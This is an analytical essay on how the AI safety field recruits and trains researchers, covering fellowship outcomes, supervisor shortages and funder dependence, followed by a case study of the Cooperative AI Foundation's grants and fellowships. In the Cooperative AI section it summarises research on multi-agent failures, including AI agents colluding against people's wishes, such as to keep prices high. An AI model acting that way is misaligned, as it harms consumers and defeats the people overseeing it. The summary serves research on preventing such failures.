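McAleese (2025) made the first count in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* by listing organisations and estimating how many full-time staff each had. McAleese had put the total at about 400 in 2022. Readers objected that the list omits Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety without using the name, and that it overcounts some broad policy institutes. The list includes only 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts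 Don’t* that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of that column, counts 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees. Kairos and Constellation made the third estimate.

McAleese found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. If 10% of researchers also leave each year and employers replace them, openings equal about 31% of existing posts. That is roughly 190 a year on McAleese's count of 620 technical staff, or 930 if the field has 3,000 researchers. Between two and 13 fellows would then finish for every research post that opened. Many fellows are students who don't need a job yet, and some want policy posts, but employers also hire people who never did a fellowship.

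Earlier alumni data suggest that about 80% of fellows stay in the field. If that held for the class of 2026, at least 1,600 people would join or remain, more than the whole field in McAleese's count. So either that count is far too low or the 80% rate will fall. The rate is based mostly on people who finished when there were fewer fellows.

### The case for more and faster entry

Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, to spend over two years. It plans to expand its workshops, its support for university groups and SPAR, and to start an incubator for new organisations. It had three staff in January 2026 and hopes to have 18 by the end of the year.

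As part of its case, Kairos now estimates that the most promising people it supports take five to nine months to do useful work, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. That would remove the usual objection to training students when advanced AI may be close, since they could contribute within a year. Kairos also reports that the number of highly qualified applicants has risen, though less than the total number of applicants. It says recent AI incidents have led more people to take seriously the risk of losing control of AI.

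The new estimate applies only to a select group, such as the top tenth of SPAR participants. Kairos bases it on how quickly people are changing course, for example by dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain. These moves show commitment, but they don't show how long people take to find their next job.

Kairos has also identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after its programmes. It found them with an AI agent and checked each one by hand. It calls the count conservative and attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work, partly because many had used no other programme. But it had no comparison group, and it does not say how many participants it searched for.

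The hypothetical programme in the first section paid $250,000 for each net addition to the field. Kairos would have to produce 200 net additions with its $50 million to match that. If 12 in every 100 placements were net additions, as in the example, Kairos would need about 1,700 placements, about 20 times as many as it has found so far. The comparison is harsh, because the money also pays for new organisations and services that other programmes will use, but it shows how much the result depends on the share of placements that are net additions.

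### The case that other people are scarce

In its 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS heard that organisations lacked senior people to supervise new staff. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors well, so employers look for people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust, since a bad hire takes up time they can't spare. Candidates who would be good in two years are hard to place, even when there is money to pay them.

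The small size of most organisations makes this worse. Of the 70 technical organisations and research groups on McAleese's list, 39 have five or fewer staff. A group of five can probably train one newcomer at a time, and it loses a good deal if the newcomer does badly.

A simple model shows why supervision could limit the whole field:

places per year = S × m / T

If S supervisors can each take m juniors, and a junior needs T years before working independently, S × m / T places open each year. With 300 supervisors, two juniors each and three years of training, that is 200 places a year. If a fraction f of juniors become supervisors and a fraction d of supervisors leave each year, the number of supervisors grows by f × m / T − d a year. With the same m and T, an f of 30% and a d of 5%, it grows by 15% a year.

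These numbers are invented, but neither formula includes the number of applicants. Doubling the number of fellows would help only if it gave supervisors better people to choose from, so that more of their juniors became supervisors or learned faster. If each supervisor took three juniors instead of two, the number of places per year would rise from 200 to 300 and the growth rate from 15% to 25%.

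Kairos and Constellation write that the field is also short of managers, founders, operations staff and grantmakers. A research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, they write, while a vacancy in one of these other roles may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five are qualified. They think each additional researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top tenth. Grantmakers are especially scarce, with perhaps 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide.

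This evidence is plausible but mostly informal, and Kairos and Constellation published theirs to announce a new programme for generalists. They also expect qualified applicants to have a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. Some jobs surely need both, but the shortage might shrink if employers asked for a little less. Kairos and Constellation accept that organisations can hire experienced outsiders for finance and legal work, but not for running programmes.

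A lack of supervision doesn't limit hiring everywhere. MATS found that some larger organisations had room for more people but could not get the posts approved internally, so more mentors would do little for them.

Kairos argues for both cases, so they are closer than they first appear. If a few people do most of the useful work, as Kairos assumes, it can make sense to train hundreds of researchers to find ten excellent ones, even when the field has no jobs for the rest. But then the programme is mainly useful for finding people, and an evaluation should also count the time spent by those who never get a job.

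### Data that could separate the two

The rapid growth of cohorts in 2025 and 2026 makes it possible to test what the field is short of. If it is short of people, the share of fellows with research jobs 18 months later should stay roughly constant as cohorts grow. If it is short of supervisors or jobs, that share should fall, and more fellows should do a second or third fellowship. The comparison would need similar applicants each year, because larger cohorts may also be weaker.

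MATS concluded that its applicants were becoming less formally credentialed, but its table shows the share with doctorates rising from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, while the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The apparent fall to 8% with doctorates in the tenth cohort is probably a fault in the data, because the shares listed for that cohort add up to only 75%.

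If supervisors and managers are the scarce group, pay data should show their salaries rising faster than those of junior researchers. Employers could also report how many juniors each senior researcher supervises and how many more they would hire with another supervisor. If many said they would hire none, that would be evidence against the argument that a shortage of supervisors limits hiring.

Kairos is building a shared database, Talent Commons, that could hold much of this information. Participants will be able to see their own profiles and opt out. Kairos intends the database mainly for recruitment but has also suggested using it to track the effects of programmes.

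### Alumni who become mentors and founders

Fellowships could ease the shortage themselves if enough alumni became supervisors or started organisations. Counting only the first job after a programme would miss this contribution, which may be much of a programme's value.

MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded organisations, of which Apollo Research is the best known. Suppose that ten of every 100 alumni become founders, with two or three founders per organisation. They would start about four organisations. At five people each, the median in McAleese's technical list, those organisations would have 20 posts. The founders would fill ten, leaving ten for the other 90 alumni, most of whom would have to look for jobs elsewhere. Larger organisations would provide considerably more posts, but few new organisations grow large.

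The number of new organisations also varies a lot from year to year. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events in the field, records 24 founded in 2024 and seven in 2025. Its compiler warns that the dataset covers recent years in more detail than early ones, so 2024 may not be the record year it appears to be. Many of the new organisations have one to five people and a narrow specialism.

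Programmes have begun to target founders directly. Kairos and Constellation designed the Generator Residency for 15 to 30 generalists, who spent the summer of 2026 running their own projects. By early November, cleverhack had listed two programmes that came out of it, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course for technical people who want to move into policy. The fellowship addresses a shortage of experienced people. MATS has since started a track for founders and field-builders. It is too early to know how many of these projects will last.

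There is less evidence on alumni who become mentors. Among the young doctors who trained at the NIH, the effect on later generations took decades to appear in full. AI safety has not had that long, and a fellow from 2023 may only now be ready to supervise anyone. MATS could add to this evidence by publishing, for each cohort, how many of its mentors are former fellows and how long they took to become mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so at that ratio it needs nearly one new mentor for each fellow it adds.

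### Dependence on a few funders

Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It funds both MATS and Kairos's expansion, and Kairos says Coefficient Giving substantially shaped its new strategy. One funder therefore pays for much of the training and much of the published analysis of whether the field needs more training. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, and MATS's interviews were unflattering to junior fellowships. But the field would learn more from hiring data collected independently of Coefficient Giving and the programs it funds.

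*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, with $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency. However, the comparison counts only individual grants, not donors' yearly totals. It includes about $59 million from all funders for 2020 and 2021, yet by its own account Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, put $81.7 million into technical safety in 2021 alone. The claim about governments may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. A government institute also pays mainly for its own work and would not necessarily fund a fellowship that lost its donor.

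AI safety lost a big donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The exchange's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given the field at least $18.7 million, and perhaps $32 million, between February and August that year. Some recipients had to return their grants. The field kept growing, but Open Philanthropy was still funding it, and ChatGPT's release that same month brought it a great deal of attention. The field would find it much harder to withstand losing its largest funder when it was getting less attention.

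### Fellowships and jobs at AI companies

AI companies now train safety researchers too. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing resources, OpenAI mentors and a desk at Constellation. Anthropic also runs a fellowship and recently added a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, according to cleverhack. These programmes bring in mentors who might not otherwise teach outsiders, and the residency is meant for the senior people the field lacks.

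MATS's interviewees said that putting safety research into a company's products is a separate kind of work that people outside the company can't study. Companies usually fill these jobs with their own engineers. OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems, so the fellowship probably won't prepare them for such jobs.

Many people also doubt whether a safety job at one of these companies should count as growth of the field. In the discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a reader asked a critic of such jobs whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind worked on safety, or if the companies filled those jobs with less capable or less worried people. The critic answered that it depends on what counts as working on safety, since engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first narrowing its uses, its setting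 and its users. On this view, safety staff may do little good if they don't narrow the company's plans.

Funders have good reason to ask about displacement. These companies can afford to fill most posts, so an alumnus who takes one mainly contributes whatever they do better than the next candidate would have. That difference could still matter a lot if the job affects how a widely used model behaves.

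Defining AI safety doesn't settle the dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the simple view that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A company's safety team would qualify. But the critics object to the work's results, not its aims, and someone may sincerely try to reduce harm while helping to sell a dangerous product.

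Company posts may also be less secure than they look. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left or announced that they would in one week of February 2026, and that ethical concerns were a common reason. They included Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. An evaluator should at least report company safety jobs separately, so that funders who disagree about their value can use the figures.

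### A field that recruits from its own community

Dependence on a few funders and employers is part of a wider criticism. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies how people in AI safety come to share beliefs and decide what counts as knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

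Ahmed and colleagues found that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction had merged into one community with shared values and methods. Its institutions support each other. A student might join a university group, read the forums, take career advice and then get a job at an AI company, encountering the same set of ideas at each step. Ahmed and colleagues argue that large donations, including the FTX Future Fund's, strengthened the community and widened its influence on how outsiders think about AI. Its members take its ideas into the companies, universities and policy organisations they join.

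Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works, so their study cannot show how many people would have held the same views or done the same jobs without the funding. They also did not study other fields in depth for comparison. New specialties often look closed from outside. The phage group, for example, also had its own summer course, its own meetings and a strong sense of what was worth working on. The co-authorship data show a similar divide on the AI ethics side.

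Even so, the study helps explain why experienced people seem so scarce. If employers want candidates who share the community's aims and have a reference from someone in it, a capable manager from a hospital or a bank will have trouble getting hired. Some of the shortage may therefore come from how the field chooses people.

Defenders answer that AI safety benefited from growing outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* accepts that the field left behind some of academia's problems, but perhaps also some of its strengths. Employers argue that a programme manager who doesn't understand the field will miss good opportunities, and that a small organisation has little room for mistakes. There is also evidence that the community is less closed than it sounds. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, maps collaboration in AI safety research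 and finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities with companies.

One commenter on LessWrong replied that they could not find the main point of Ahmed and colleagues' introduction. That complaint is about the writing and does not address the argument about funding and recruitment.

### Training people as AI takes on more research

AI systems may also change which people are worth training. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who can choose good problems, direct AI systems and work well with others. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years.

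The employers' experience so far favours senior staff. Experienced engineers notice and correct an AI system's bad program designs, while junior engineers often accept what it produces, and someone has to rewrite the code later. Most of the employers currently want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Much of what fellowships teach is how to do this work, but it is also the work these employers most expect AI to take over. Kairos and Constellation also think that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work, and they see this as a reason to train generalists.

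Supporters of junior training have two good answers. First, the benefit may come early enough. If a fellow who finishes in December 2026 takes seven months to start useful work, and demand for junior technical staff falls at some point between late 2027 and late 2030, the fellow would have between a few months and just over three years of useful work before then. If the next few years matter most, as many in the field believe, even one year of that work could be worth funding. Second, fellows can learn different skills. A MATS staff member suggested that new research ideas could become more valuable once AI can test them quickly, so a programme might spend less time on running experiments and more on choosing them.

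Both answers depend on forecasts. When a reader asked, MATS said it had not formally checked the predictions in its 2024 report on hiring. Its impression was that the main types of researcher the report described still applied and that the emphasis had shifted.

Cutting junior jobs, as employers expect to do, would create a further difficulty that no training programme can solve alone. Researchers usually learn to choose good problems by working for years on problems other people have chosen, often in those jobs. In the model above, fewer juniors would mean fewer supervisors later, when employers say they will most need experienced judgement. An organisation that wants senior researchers in 2030 may have to keep some junior posts that AI could already fill more cheaply.

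## Cooperative AI as a test of seeding a small field

Cooperative AI is small enough that someone could almost trace how each researcher entered the field, which is no longer possible for AI safety. It began with one paper and one donor, and its fellows still join in groups of 10 or 15.

### What the field studies

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defined the field as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. One of its examples is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room, but only if the car could commit to not staying in that lane, and if it can't, both may be worse off. The paper groups such problems under four headings: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they can rely on, and building institutions such as norms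 and laws. The main tools are game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and multi-agent learning, in which several AI systems learn while adapting to one another.

Alignment alone would not solve these problems. Two AI assistants could each serve its owner faithfully and still end up in a harmful conflict, because the owners want different things.

Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had neglected these situations. Many of its famous successes were in games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

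### A planned beginning

The paper went through more than a year of drafts before a NeurIPS workshop on the subject in December 2020. Its authors knew that people had studied multi-agent systems for decades. They described a research field as "a bet about where productive conversations lie", and they were betting that researchers in scattered areas would achieve more with a shared name, vocabulary and goal.

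*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper, led to the creation of a $15 million foundation, according to GovAI's summary of it. A commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in May 2021, and four of the commentary's six authors had also written the 2020 paper. The money came from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit previously called Polaris Ventures. The nonprofit also committed $3 million that September to help set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page.

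Some of this research would have happened anyway. Dafoe and colleagues noted that another group had published a similar call in November 2020, mostly about cooperation between people and machines. They also noted that multi-agent learning already seemed to be turning towards cooperative games. Companies have since released AI agents that act on their users' behalf, which would have drawn attention to the subject even without a foundation.

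The foundation's second agenda, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high. The report also lists seven risk factors, including private information, difficulty making credible commitments, and feedback between systems that adapt to one another. Compared with the first agenda, it shifts the emphasis somewhat from promoting cooperation to preventing harm.

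### What the foundation has paid for

The foundation's published grant lists and announcements give most of the figures below.

| Activity | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 2021 to July 2025 | 17 published grants, about $3.7 million in total |
| Melting Pot contest | 2023 | 117 teams, 672 submissions |
| Concordia contest | 2024 | 197 participants, 878 submissions |
| Doctoral fellowship, first cohort | 2025 | 16 fellows, 177 applications |
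| Doctoral fellowship, second cohort | 2026 | 14 fellows, 240 applications |
| Summer school, Marlow, England | July 2025 | Over 65 participants |
| Summer school, Toronto | August 2026 | 45 participants |
| Cape Town fellowship | January to April 2026 | 10 fellows, over 1,000 applicants |

Both contests were part of NeurIPS and tested how well AI agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners or in mixed-motive situations. The foundation has also run workshops, online seminars and a 2024 retreat in Santa Cruz for senior researchers.

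AI Safety South Africa ran the Cape Town fellowship with the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative and a research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence. The foundation provided money, research oversight and access to mentors. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), an appeal for donations, put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow for three months. At the time, the organisers had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15, because they thought six were too few for a useful network.

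### Outcomes, and who measured them

The foundation and its partners produced all the published results. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025), an associate director of the foundation, wrote that 74% of people at the 2024 summer school felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most participants in the Santa Cruz retreat said it had started new collaborations. Tilli acknowledged that the report mainly covered activities and that it was too early to judge long-term impact.

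The summer school figure is weak evidence about recruitment, since people who apply for a week of talks on cooperative AI are already interested in the subject. The claim about the retreat is more useful because anyone can check it. More than two years have passed, long enough for some of those collaborations to have produced papers.

The Cape Town organisers have published an impact report and the fellows' research posters. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a final showcase with more than 80 guests. Two fellows, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, presented a tool there for testing whether AI agents can represent people's views in a debate, and four months later they presented related work together at the Toronto summer school. That is encouraging, but none of these accounts compares the fellows with the hundreds of applicants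 who didn't get in.

The 35% rise in applications for the doctoral fellowship is not good evidence that the foundation enlarged the field, either. Applications to SPAR, the AI safety programme, more than doubled in six months, so interest in the whole area was growing quickly.

The fellows' biographies suggest a good deal of selection. At least nine of the 30 doctoral fellows had a supervisor who had led or co-led one of the foundation's research grants, and one already worked for the foundation. These students had probably found the subject before they applied. Six of the 30 had also attended MATS or were attending it when they were chosen. The foundation had funded one of them, Zora Che, to attend MATS, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. If Che has a long career in the field, both programmes could count it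 among their results.

### How far it has become a specialty

As a field, Cooperative AI is strongest in having shared problems. Its two agendas list questions for newcomers, and people outside the foundation have begun to use the second. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a category for multi-agent risks and cites Hammond and colleagues' seven factors, though it divides the risks differently.

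The same people also keep appearing in the field's papers and programmes. The 2020 paper had eight authors, and three of them also co-wrote the 2025 report, which had 44 authors from 30 institutions. At least 12 of the 44 were the foundation's staff, affiliates, grant recipients or doctoral fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) names eight people who won prizes or honourable mentions, and six of them had held the foundation's doctoral or Cape Town fellowships. But the foundation organised many of the occasions where these people met, so nobody knows how often they would meet without it.

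The field is weaker on venues and academic posts. Researchers have a regular summer school, but they mostly publish and compete at general machine-learning conferences. FOCAL has the subject in its name, but none of the 17 published grants created a permanent professorship, and most of the grants last one to three years. In Mullins's terms, the field is somewhere between a network and a cluster, because it has a name, a programme and students, but few jobs of its own.

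Until recently it also had essentially one donor. Macroscopic Ventures funded both the foundation and FOCAL, and it has supported the Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosts one of the foundation's grants. This changed in June 2026, when Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a joint fund of up to $10 million. Single grants can be up to $1 million, twice the largest the foundation had previously listed. One call for proposals does not provide a steady income, however, and the foundation's advertisement for its first chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), included "building a diversified funding base" among the duties.

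### Growing the subject inside departments

The foundation has given most of its research money to universities, which received 15 of the 17 grants. The best example is at Oxford, where a grant of £166,370 helped Jakob Foerster's new laboratory hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. By January 2025 Schroeder de Witt was co-supervising two of the foundation's first 16 doctoral fellows. One modest grant had therefore helped produce a supervisor within about four years, and AI safety employers say they lack supervisors. Without it, Schroeder de Witt might well have found another post, but perhaps not one so close to cooperative AI.

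Universities also pay most of the costs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living stipend. For the price of one Cape Town place, the foundation could give a doctoral student these budgets for 2.7 years, or about 32 months. If a Cape Town fellow would otherwise have done no cooperative AI research, the place adds three months of it. The doctoral budgets would add as much if they raised the share of time the student spent on the subject by about nine percentage points. The comparison leaves out staff time and whatever either fellow does later, but it shows that influencing people whom someone else already employs can be cheap.

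Cooperative AI risks being absorbed into the larger fields and departments where its researchers work. Foerster's laboratory works broadly on learning in multi-agent settings, and a department that hires one of its graduates may simply want a good machine-learning researcher. In the biographies the foundation published, only five of the 30 doctoral fellows used the term "cooperative AI" for their own work or interests, not counting the names of organisations. The others mostly wrote about subjects such as game theory, human-computer interaction or AI safety. The biographies are short, and someone may work on a problem for years without using the funder's name for it. But researchers who don't use the field's name will find it harder to ask a university for a post in it.

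Law and economics shows that a subject can keep its name within existing schools if it has centres with their own money. FOCAL is the nearest equivalent. Being based at a university doesn't make FOCAL independent, because its $3 million and the foundation's further $500,000 came from the same original donor. The foundation's grant was due to end in 2025, so whether FOCAL keeps its students and attracts other money is an early test of whether the field can last.

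### Building separate programmes

The Cape Town fellowship offered things a university department can't easily provide. Fellows spent three months working full-time on topics the foundation considered important, with support from research managers and mentors from several countries. They didn't need a local professor who already worked on cooperative AI. The programme also offered a route into the field for people who would struggle to get a visa for Britain or the United States. Two members of the foundation's first doctoral cohort got some practice at supervision by helping to run it, Claude Formanek as a research manager and Ratip Emin Berker as an assistant mentor.

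A separate organisation can also decide the field's scope. Few departments would have had a reason to bring together 44 people from 30 institutions for the 2025 report. The foundation also gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute a small grant to study how interacting AI agents might threaten international security, a subject that few computer scientists could pursue for a doctorate.

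Funding is the obvious weakness. The Cape Town fellowship had ten fellows, fewer than its organisers wanted, even with support from several funders. Its fellows have to find somewhere else to go after three months, whereas doctoral students whose fellowships end still have a supervisor and a department.

A separate organisation doesn't guarantee a fixed focus either. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that the label could become an "amorphous cloud of meaning". The foundation accepted in its advertisement for a chief executive that its basic understanding of cooperative AI might need to change. The 2026 joint fund is called *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, and its four priority areas all concern groups of AI agents. According to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), the first of three papers that inspired the fund was Google DeepMind's own, on "Distributional AGI Safety". If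 "multi-agent safety" replaces "cooperative AI", research on dangerous interactions between agents will probably do well, while research on using AI to help people settle disputes may still depend on the foundation.

Departments look like the better choice for most of the foundation's money. Computer science departments already employ people who study multi-agent systems, so the foundation doesn't have to create a profession. Its separate programmes seem most useful where departments do little, such as bringing scattered researchers together or reaching people with no suitable supervisor nearby. If the fellows now finishing their doctorates can't find jobs that let them continue their research, one or two permanent posts in the subject would help more than another cohort.

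### What the foundation could measure now

The doctoral fellowship is the easiest place to start. The foundation rejected 387 of the 417 applications in the fellowship's first two rounds, though some people may have applied twice. The third round closes on 20 December 2026, so the foundation still has time to ask applicants for permission to follow their careers. It should also keep one definitive count of applications, because Tilli gave 150 for the first round, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gave 177.

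With about 15 fellows a year, a comparison between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed out would be far too small to detect a modest effect on careers. But nearly all the applicants will be doctoral students with a public record of papers, and the foundation could follow them all. Two and four years later, someone who didn't know who had won could judge what share of each applicant's papers dealt with cooperation problems. Many of those turned down will presumably still finish a doctorate, so their choice of topic should be more informative than whether they stayed in research.

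The research proposals offer a better opportunity. Every applicant submits two pages on what they want to study, and the current call includes the question of how likely very similar work is to happen soon anyway. The foundation can check the answers. Assessors could write down a probability for each proposal before making awards, and three years later an outsider could look for the research that unsuccessful applicants had proposed. If most of it exists, the fellowship mainly supports work that would have happened without it. If the assessors gave those projects a 30% chance on average and 70% of them went ahead, the foundation would also know it had overrated its effect.

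It could do the same with rejected research grants, which involve much larger sums. For the field as a whole, an annual list of papers could record how many acknowledge money from the foundation or Macroscopic Ventures. If that share fell while the total number of papers held steady or rose, it would be good evidence that others had begun to fund the subject. The list should include work under other names, such as "multi-agent safety", or a change of label will look like the end of the research. It should also record where former fellows work and whether they supervise students.
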